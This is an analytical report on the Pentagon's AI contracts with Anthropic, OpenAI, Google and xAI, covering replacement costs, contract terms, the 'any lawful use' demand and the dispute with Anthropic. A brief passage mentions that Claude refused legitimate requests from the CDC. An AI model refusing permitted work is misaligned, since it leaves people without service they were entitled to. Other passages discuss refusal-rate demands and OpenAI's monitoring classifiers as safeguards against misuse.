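It is hard to tell how much of this depended on Claude. One anonymous official said language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. But Maven already worked well without them. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Most of that period came before Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Claude improved Maven, but Maven could do much of its work without Claude, and this weakened Anthropic's position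 when the Pentagon turned against the company.

### Who has leverage in this chain

The government has leverage at almost every step. It decides who gets a clearance, which cloud services may handle which data and whether a new model passes its tests. Officials could pressure a developer by delaying an approval, without asking it to change a rule, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from ordinary bureaucratic delay. They do not seem to have done this to Anthropic before 2026, since it received its clearance and cloud authorizations while its restrictions were in force. The government later shut Anthropic out openly, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government won on appeal that September.

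A prime contractor can also drop a model. Palantir's AIP lets commercial customers choose from a catalog of language models, and Palantir says its software can work with any of them. A developer that reaches the military only through such a platform could lose all its military users at once, even if the Pentagon never cancels a contract with the developer.

The same arrangement makes the developer's usage policy hard to enforce. If an officer broke Anthropic's terms, Anthropic would normally have to complain to the contractor that had agreed to them, and the contractor would then have to confront its own customer. Palantir had little reason to confront the Pentagon. Its Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026).

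But Anthropic was the first frontier developer on these classified networks, and for a while the security approvals that had slowed it down also kept its rivals out. Michael complained in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He said he could not easily turn on other models because connecting one to a classified system takes a lot of work. This may help explain why he was still exchanging contract language with Amodei in early March, after Hegseth had announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Anthropic's advantage could last only until other developers got through the same approvals, and within months OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, had agreed to supply classified networks.

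### What it cost to replace Claude

In March 2026 the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. According to Reuters, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its Maven software because it contained prompts and workflows made with Claude. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so engineers have to test prompts on the new model and often rewrite them.

The replacements also needed security approval before they could run on a classified system. Changing software at the Pentagon can be "excruciating", a researcher named Kahn told Scientific American, and even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Users who had spent months learning which of Claude's answers needed a second look also had to adjust to a new model that makes different mistakes.

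Nobody appears to have published the cost of replacing Claude. The $1 billion figure is the potential value of Palantir's contracts, which the company risked losing if it kept Claude in Maven. Before the ban, a Pentagon official told reporters that removing Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass", a remark that Anthropic quotes in its complaint.

Palantir appears to have replaced Claude in Maven within about four and a half months of the ban. On March 20 a Marine Corps colonel confirmed that the Marines would use Maven without Claude (Rozouvan and Barton 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved to other models by September 10, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The estimate assumes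 that "months" means at least two.

In October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said replacing Anthropic's AI had had no operational impact. Maven's users could now build applications with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, or with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

Both men had reasons to make the switch sound easy. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar was using the ability to change models to sell Palantir's software. Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. That may be true, but he was probably comparing new models with an older Claude. The switch caused no publicly known failure.

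Smaller contractors may have had a harder time. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon work. The associations also complained that nobody had explained what to do about products already built partly with Claude. This is difficult for a software company, which may have no record of which lines of code an AI model wrote. The disruption also spread beyond defense. One company with a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

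Much of this is a one-time expense. Once a contractor has rebuilt its product to run on several models, dropping one of them costs less. Michael has also said that the Pentagon will never again rely on a single model. The next developer to refuse a demand will therefore have less protection than Anthropic had.

Palantir is much harder to replace. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS reports that the department's 2027 request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. The model developers now compete for users on a platform that the Pentagon has committed to keeping.

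## The 2025 Pentagon agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and separate agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, and DefenseScoop's headline, "Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms", was typical of the coverage. But the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to each company at signing.

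### Four almost identical agreements

The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's award as a prototype other transaction agreement for a fixed amount, so the Pentagon pays a set sum and does not reimburse costs. The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists three more awards on the same terms, to Anthropic, Google Public Sector (the Google subsidiary that sells to governments) and AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. AIQ Phase must be xAI's contracting company, since xAI was the only other winner the Pentagon announced that day.

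The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 under each agreement. Sources differ on how long the agreements last. The official notices listed July 2026 as the expected completion date for all four companies, but Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement, and its entry in the contract database, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, gives an end date of July 2027. OpenAI's agreement was due to end in June 2026 until an amendment added a year, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*.

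All four notices said in one vague sentence that the companies would develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges" in warfighting and in "enterprise" work, the Pentagon's term for running its own organization. The announced aim was agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

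Each company described the work to suit itself. OpenAI (2025) wrote about cyber defense and administrative tasks, such as helping service members get health care and making sense of purchasing data. It did not mention warfighting, which was in the official notice. It said every use had to comply with its usage policies. Anthropic said it would fine-tune prototypes on the Pentagon's data and help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Google offered the Pentagon its own AI chips, its software for building agents and its data centers across the continental United States, promoting its cloud services at least as much as its model (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). xAI used the occasion to launch Grok for Government, a set of products that any federal agency could buy.

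Anthropic's rules on military use were still much stricter than Google's or xAI's, yet all four companies received the same contract ceiling and first payment. The Pentagon therefore did not pay more for looser rules in July 2025. It might have turned away a company that banned all military work, but by then none of the four did.

The Pentagon was not choosing companies for good behavior either. It gave xAI an agreement days after an update to the company's Grok chatbot produced a stream of racist and antisemitic comments, including one in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". President Trump had also fallen out with Elon Musk before the award and threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. When DefenseScoop asked whether anyone had vetted the four companies' models before the awards, a defense official said the agreements were meant to draw on the companies' technology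 and talent, which did not answer the question.

### What the contract papers show

Much more detail came out in September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages covering the original agreements with all four companies and some later amendments. The outlet obtained the pages by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, but the government had redacted large parts of them. The Intercept is not a neutral party, since it is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but its main findings rest on quoted contract language.

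The stated purpose of the prototypes was to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". To that end, all four agreements set up an exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, and would comment on the department's AI strategy. Some meetings would be classified. Google was also to report on how U.S. adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible AI use.

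Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations through discussion. They were also to forecast risks from their companies' next models so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise".

The exchange of information may have influenced the companies more than the money did. According to the contracts, the briefings on missions and threats were meant "to inform development / release of technologies". Developers train their models to do well on the tests they care about, so a customer that supplies a test of military tasks can change a model without demanding changes. The Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement" of frontier models in fields such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. None of this proves that military data or tests changed the models the companies sell to everyone else, since the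 refinement may have been limited to special versions for the government.

The agreements also gave the companies influence over the Pentagon, because a supplier that advises it on AI strategy can steer it toward buying more AI. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, who had criticized OpenAI's new usage policy in 2024, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She argued that their forecasts so far offered little evidence and focused on speculative dangers that suited them, and she wanted independent assessments instead. Her objection is strong if the Pentagon relies on these forecasts alone, but it would be odd for the military not to ask developers, who know things about their unreleased models that no outside assessor could know.

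Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI in warfare at the University of Cambridge, went further. She said that Anthropic and OpenAI had cast doubt on their firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance by announcing them long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". That phrase is not enough to support her conclusion, because it appears in a list of fields where models might help and covers supply drones and network defenses as well as weapons. There is better evidence for her broader point that company staff were working much more closely with the military than the public had known.

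OpenAI's staff came closest to military operations. A version of its agreement dated February 27, 2026, extended the work to classified networks and provided for company engineers to be embedded with the military to help personnel set up and use the system. OpenAI could send them to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run US operations in each part of the world. Engineers there would probably learn a good deal about how the military uses the model, giving OpenAI some of the knowledge that Anthropic lacked when Claude ran inside Palantir's software. But their job would be to make the system work for officers in the field, which would make it awkward for them to question a particular use.

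The redactions cover the parts that would best show who controls the technology. The government withheld the descriptions of work added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out an entire section titled "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February 27 version. That section might give OpenAI real powers to check on its model, or reserve them all for the Pentagon. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence that their terms differ, because The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements covering classified networks.

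### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that an updated version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", a phrase that caused a separate dispute. OpenAI and the government both signed a separate sheet on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day.

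OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said The Intercept had an early draft from the Pentagon, and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also called the document a draft, and its spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said no current contract with OpenAI contains the phrase, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026).

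The draft explanation is open to doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to look into it.

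Bliss's word "current" also limits his statement, which would still be true if OpenAI had signed the clause on February 6 and the February 27 version had replaced it. OpenAI's statement would then be false, because Evans said the company had never agreed to such language. Evans's denial deserves some weight because it is specific and a single signed page could disprove it.

The Pentagon almost certainly asked for the clause, since even OpenAI says the department proposed it. Nobody has established that OpenAI agreed. If OpenAI's account is right, the company turned down a Pentagon request early in 2026 and still got its classified agreement within weeks, which would be a small example of a developer refusing the Pentagon without losing its business.

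The request for "minimal" refusals matters because a model's built-in refusals, unlike contract terms, work without anyone enforcing them. OpenAI could have kept every ban in its contract and still delivered a model that followed nearly any instruction from an officer. But the Pentagon may only have wanted to avoid refusals of legitimate requests, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had encountered with Claude. "Minimal" could mean few mistaken refusals or almost no refusals of any kind, and heavy redactions hide any definition the document may have contained.

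### The ceilings compared with the companies' revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue, its recent revenue projected over a full year, had reached $10 billion by June 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025). Even if the Pentagon had spent up to the contract's $200 million ceiling over two years, the average of $100 million a year would have been about 1% of that revenue. The $2 million actually committed equaled less than two hours of revenue at that rate.

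Anthropic was well under half OpenAI's size at the time, so the ceiling on its agreement was probably worth 2% or 3% of its revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so $100 million is a few hundredths of a percent of its revenue.

xAI is the exception. Its annualized revenue was only $100 million in December 2024, according to *xAI (company)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and therefore a weak source. If the figure is right, full payment would have doubled the company's income at that date, though xAI had surely grown by the following July. The money could thus have mattered most to the one developer of the four that had no military restrictions to give up.

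The shares have shrunk since then. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, which reduces its ceiling to 0.2% of revenue. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, and their two ceilings together are at most 0.2% of that.

The Pentagon also seems to have spent very little of what it could. HigherGov's record of OpenAI's agreement, last updated on March 31, 2026, shows total obligations of $1,999,999, one dollar more than at signing nine months earlier. OpenAI had agreed to work on classified networks a month before that update. The Pentagon may be paying for the classified work under another contract, or may not be reporting it. When it announced agreements for classified networks with several companies in May 2026, it did not say how much it was paying any of them, the Miami Herald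 reported. An official said some of those companies did not yet have a formal contract.

The companies may well have lost money on the prototypes. At the salaries frontier developers pay, $2 million covers a handful of engineers for a year, and the agreements also called for briefings, seminars, exercises and forecasts. Direct payments therefore cannot explain why OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would change a rule they cared about. They also cannot explain Meta's exemption, because Meta had no such agreement.

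### What else the agreements were worth

The hope of follow-on work is a better explanation, because some companies did get more work. Scale AI, the contractor that had adapted Meta's Llama for the military, won a $100 million Pentagon agreement in September 2025. By the following May, the Pentagon had raised it to $500 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). A Scale executive said the department had been "pushing the limits" of the first agreement.

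The frontier developers' own follow-on work has been slower or harder to see. OpenAI's October 2025 contract with US Cyber Command was worth only $3.5 million, although the command committed all of it at once, according to HigherGov. Grok and ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), almost nine months after Google's Gemini.

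Even a much larger agreement would not make the Pentagon a dominant customer. If the ceiling on OpenAI's agreement had grown fivefold, as Scale's did, and the Pentagon had spent all of it over two years, OpenAI would have received $500 million a year, or 5% of its revenue in mid-2025 and 1% in late 2026.

The whole defense AI market is larger than these agreements. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) suggested that the companies were responding to a Pentagon budget request for billions of dollars for AI and autonomous systems. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) later counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked in one fiscal year for the defense work of nine AI companies. But it chose companies that had recent CDAO awards or owned a large stake in a company that had one, so the total probably includes a lot of ordinary cloud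 computing. Money requested for autonomous drones would not pay for chatbots either. The developers could reasonably expect more defense money than they were getting, but no one could have said how much.

The agreements also showed other buyers that the Pentagon trusted these companies. OpenAI's national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, called the project "a major milestone" for the company's government business, Breaking Defense reported. OpenAI and Anthropic needed the endorsement less than it might seem. OpenAI was already working with NASA, the Treasury and three national laboratories that do nuclear weapons research. A week before its award, Anthropic had announced that one of those laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, would offer Claude to more than 10,000 staff. The endorsement was probably worth more to xAI, which had just been through the Grok scandal.

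A company can lose much more by falling out with the government than it gained from the government's endorsement. When Hegseth announced in February 2026 that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, Fortune (2026) wrote that the move could seriously damage the company's business. The danger came from how other customers might react, since Anthropic could easily have survived without a $200 million agreement. A developer with no government business would have had less reason to fear such an announcement, because the Pentagon would have had no existing work to remove it from.

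The developers also got regular access to officials. A company that learns of the department's AI plans before its rivals do can build products to fit them, and one that comments on the plans can try to change them. The value of this access is uncertain. It did not protect Anthropic in 2026, and because all four companies had it, none gained much advantage over the others.

### Nearly free models for civilian agencies

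On August 5, 2025, three weeks after the July awards, the General Services Administration (GSA) added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the catalog from which federal agencies can order on agreed terms (GSA, 2025). The next day it offered each agency a business version of ChatGPT for $1 (GSA, 2025). Anthropic matched the price on August 12 and extended its offer to Congress and the courts (GSA, 2025).

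Google charged less, at 47 cents, Fortune (2025) reported. In September, Meta arranged free access to Llama, and xAI charged 42 cents. xAI's offer ran for 18 months, the longest so far, and included engineers to help agencies set up the software, according to GSA (2025).

These prices were not based on costs. OpenAI later said its normal license fee for government users was $15 per person per month. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $1.8 million a year for what OpenAI was offering at $1.

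The price cuts fit a common pattern in which software companies give a product away to win customers who will pay later. Employees get used to a model and agencies build their procedures around it, which makes the model harder to replace. GSA saw this risk and kept the agreements short so that no single model would dominate. It also said it liked "strong competition and market tension" among the suppliers. Because five developers offered nearly the same thing at very low prices, an agency that disliked one company's terms could switch to another at no extra cost.

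The offers are good evidence that the developers wanted the government as a customer for reasons other than immediate income, but weak evidence that the government could make them change their rules. Anthropic got its $1 agreement with its restrictions on weapons and surveillance still in place, and GSA is not known to have asked the company to remove them.

The period of low prices has already ended for some agencies. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (September 2026) replaced the $1 offer with free licenses and half-price usage, and extended both to state and local governments. GSA said this would give agencies more than two years of stable prices. In a later GSA price list, Anthropic also charges by usage, at a 40% discount until January 2029, while Google and xAI keep their 47-cent and 42-cent offers until early 2027.

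## The demand for "any lawful use" and how each developer answered

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform the department was about to open to its workforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department told Anthropic it would have to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". No earlier Pentagon demand of this kind to a frontier developer is publicly known.

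The dispute began over GenAI.mil, although people use the platform for desk work. Vincent reports that the version of ChatGPT now on it is for unclassified documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration. But the department seems to have wanted the same terms everywhere, and Hegseth planned to extend GenAI.mil to three million people at every level of classification.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), citing news reports, gives a different origin for the demand. It says the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked about it, and the Pentagon responded by demanding that AI companies allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes." But the court found that the demand came months before the operation, so Anthropic's question cannot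 have prompted it, though the question may have hardened the Pentagon's position.

The demand became general policy on January 9, 2026, when the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy memorandum signed by Hegseth. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services. He wrote that the department must use models free from usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". In the same paragraph, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he also rejected models with ideological "tuning".

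The rest of the memorandum is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of models that do not reliably do what people intend. Developers' restrictions were one of many obstacles, along with security approvals, testing and hiring rules.

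### What the clause changes

Military users of a model with a usage policy must follow both the government's rules and the developer's. An "any lawful use" clause removes the developer's rules, leaving only the government's, some of which are much weaker than others. Only Congress can change a statute, but a president can rewrite an executive order, and the defense secretary can rewrite a department directive. Breaking a directive is also not necessarily illegal, so a developer that has agreed to every lawful use may have no contractual ground to object.

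The clause also affects who interprets the rules. Under a usage policy, the developer can at least argue about what its own words mean. Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon's lawyers decide first whether a use is lawful, and on a classified network very few outsiders will learn enough to challenge their decision.

Hegseth's memorandum also made the department's own rules easier to set aside by creating a "Barrier Removal Board" under Emil Michael's office. The board meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute. It is unclear whether it could waive the directive on autonomous weapons, which has its own waiver procedure. Liang took the "any lawful use" order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

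### Analyzing purchased data on Americans

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of location records for tens of millions of phones in the United States. The records don't include names, but it is easy to match a phone to a person from its locations at night and during working hours. An analyst could do this by hand for a few people, but a language model working as an agent could do it for everyone in the dataset, add their purchases and browsing, write a profile of each person and flag the ones who went to a protest.

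The first step seems to be routine. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Hegseth in July that the department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. She also asked whether it buys location data in bulk and whether it analyzes such data with AI.

The law forbids less here than most people would expect. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order for electronic surveillance inside the country. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from their phone company. But the court did not decide whether the government may buy similar records from a broker, and agencies have continued to buy them. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the military's part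 in domestic law enforcement, but an office could also use the profiles for other purposes.

Policy adds considerably more protection. Executive Order 12333 governs how intelligence agencies handle information about Americans, and Pentagon directives require a defined foreign intelligence purpose, so an office could not properly profile protesters out of curiosity. But the government can change these rules without Congress. The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but it does not restrict surveillance that is authorized and lawful, and it creates no right enforceable in court.

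A developer's ban on mass surveillance would rule out the analysis itself, even if the purchase was legal and the purpose approved. The ban adds most in this example because the law restricts so little. It would also be hard to apply. A dataset bought to track foreign agents will include records on millions of Americans, and the Pentagon and a developer could sincerely disagree about whether searching it counts as mass surveillance.

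### A weapon that picks its own targets

Suppose a commander sends drones into an area to destroy missile launchers. The drones lose radio contact, and an onboard model selects which vehicles to attack without anyone approving the individual targets.

No statute forbids this, and neither does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The law of war still requires the commander to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. Congress has mainly asked for information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must tell the defense committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, notify Congress of waivers, and report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

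The directive requires approvals and testing. If the drones' software changes, for example through machine learning, they must be tested again. But the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". The Congressional Research Service explains that the human judgment the directive requires is a decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The commander in this example made that decision by choosing the area and launching the drones.

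A developer's restriction would keep its model out of the drones even after the Pentagon had tested and approved them. In early 2026 such a restriction had little effect on the military, which was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The restriction also would not have covered the more realistic case in which a model ranks targets and an officer quickly approves them one after another, a kind of work Anthropic never objected to.

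The rules for this example may already be changing. NSPM-11 ordered an update due by September 3, 2026. In late July Tan was still arguing about what it should contain, and no new version appears to be public.

### The argument over a vendor's veto

The Pentagon's first argument is about who should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the law, and officers answer to both through a chain of command, while technology executives answer to none of them. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it, and President Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution.

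This argument applies whether or not Anthropic's two restrictions are good ones. If one supplier can set limits beyond those in the law, so can another, whose politics may be very different. A commander would have to know which company's model each system used and what that company thought about the mission. Terms such as "mass surveillance" have no settled meaning, so a supplier might declare a breach during an operation. Michael wrote that Anthropic's supply chain risk rose when it insisted on terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law".

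The word "veto" is too strong, though, because it suggests that Anthropic could stop an operation, and the company had no way to switch Claude off. A restriction that the buyer knows about in advance is closer to a limit on the uses a product is sold for. A buyer who objects can normally choose another product, but in early 2026 the Pentagon had no other frontier model ready on its classified networks. The Pentagon was therefore reasonable to worry about depending on Anthropic, but the way to reduce that dependence was to add a second supplier.

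Anthropic made a different argument for each restriction. It argued that Claude was not good enough for use in autonomous weapons. Language models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when they act without supervision. In an autonomous weapon, such a mistake could kill civilians or American soldiers. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", so his objection was to current models and would presumably lapse as they improved. In a January 15 email, he wrote that Anthropic had based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not "second-guessing" the military's expertise.

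A developer that has seen its model fail in thousands of its own tests has information that a buyer in a hurry may lack. The Pentagon tests its weapons and could check Claude's reliability itself, but that is less reassuring because the department had just ordered its officials to treat testing and certification as possible "blockers" and to approach trade-offs between risks as if at war.

On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law was out of date. Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways that legislators had not anticipated. Much of the old protection was practical, since the government could collect a great deal of data but could not pay enough people to read it. Once a model can read all of it, much more surveillance is possible under the same law. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans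 than its user had intended.

The Pentagon's democratic argument is stronger against this second restriction, because whether the law should be stricter is a question for Congress, and a supplier has no special standing to answer it. But Anthropic had the ordinary right not to sell. It told the department that dropping the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values", and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military to another vendor. The Pentagon could have accepted that offer without settling the argument about democracy.

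### The negotiation from December to March

Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions that the Pentagon had objected to, and held out only on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. This is better evidence of contracting leverage than anything in 2024, because the Pentagon made a specific demand and Anthropic then changed most of its position. It is not known exactly which restrictions Anthropic agreed to drop, or how much they mattered to it.

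Amodei and Michael negotiated by email from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, exchanging draft contract language. The most damaging story about Anthropic came from a meeting on December 4. In a March 2026 court declaration, Michael said the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. He had earlier described this as Anthropic claiming "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

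The court saw the same proposal as an offer to relax the policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself. This is logically right, since a ban with exceptions is looser than a ban without them. But an officer who had to call Anthropic for an exception while missiles were in the air would not see the offer as generous. Under a flat ban, the military would know in advance to use something else, whereas an exception granted by phone would leave a decision to the supplier during the operation. If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic's attempt to be flexible made the accusation of a veto more plausible.

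In January both sides also started arguing in public. Hegseth issued his memorandum on the 9th, and the press quoted him as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published a long essay that month calling for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject in a New York Times interview on February 12. In their emails, Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise".

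When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses or face government sanctions. Two days later, Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He added that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

Drafting continued after Hegseth announced on February 27 that he was excluding Anthropic. On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" and attached new contract language. The company received its formal designation as a supply chain risk the same day.

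Michael's email is hard to reconcile with the two sides' public positions. Hegseth said the department would never waver, and Amodei would not give up either restriction. The Pentagon had just agreed with OpenAI on a text that mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons but tied both to existing law, so the two sides were probably approaching a similar text. A less likely explanation is that Michael was being optimistic to get a signature.

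### OpenAI's agreement

A few hours after the announcement against Anthropic, Hegseth and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced an agreement in principle, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *All Lawful Use*. Altman said he had guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Observers suspected these were weaker than the ones Hegseth had just rejected.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses, so readers can partly check this. No other developer has published its terms. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with "operational requirements" and established safety protocols. The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

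The second half of that sentence removes much of the restriction in the first. No statute requires human control of weapons, and the Pentagon's directive requires human judgment, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from control. The drones in the example above might therefore comply with the clause. OpenAI also announced a "red line" against any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the published contract language is narrower.

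The original surveillance clause had similar problems. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", as consistent with the listed laws and policies. This wording did not cover monitoring under a few constraints, and data that anyone can buy may not count as private. After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on March 2 that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The parties understand this to cover "deliberate tracking", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

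This was an improvement because it names the purchased data that the first version left out, but two weaknesses remain. The words "intentionally" and "deliberately" may leave room for an analysis aimed at foreigners that also sweeps in Americans. A government lawyer could also read the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", as reducing the whole clause to what the law already requires. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, but the contract language OpenAI quoted does not include that assurance. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messages that week only raised more questions about how far it would go for the government.

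If the March 2 language means what it appears to mean, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI that goes beyond the law, days after excluding Anthropic for insisting on one. The Pentagon may see no contradiction, since according to OpenAI it already considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. In that case, the clause rules out nothing the Pentagon thought it was allowed to do. But the same would be true of Anthropic's surveillance restriction, which would mean the dispute was about who gets to write the rule.

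OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards than on contract terms. It said it would run the model only in the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its safety systems, update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and involve engineers with security clearances. It argued that other developers had weakened their models' safeguards for national-security work and relied on usage policies. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangement, under which the company could neither see nor block a breach. If OpenAI can monitor for misuse on a classified network, its protection is better in that respect, even though its contract is looser.

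The evidence for this is OpenAI's own description, and the government blacked out the "System Oversight" section when it released the February 27 version of the agreement. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in early March, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", but he was a rival who had just lost the customer, so his opinion doesn't settle the matter either.

OpenAI's requirement that its models run in the cloud rules out some autonomous weapons but not all. OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself, and it does not supply models that way. Militaries want autonomous weapons largely for places where communications fail, and a model in a distant data center can't be used there. But a drone with a working data link could still take instructions from the cloud.

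OpenAI also says its contract locks in the surveillance and weapons laws and policies in force when it was signed, so that later changes could not loosen its terms. The published text supports this only in part. It cites the weapons directive dated January 25, 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The limit on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, and none of the quoted language excludes later amendments to the surveillance laws.

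OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. To do that, it would have to detect the breach and be willing to cut off the military a few months or years after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

### Google's and xAI's terms

Google reached its agreement for classified work in late April. It has not published the contract, and the known terms come from a report by The Information that other outlets repeated. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties reportedly agreed that the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

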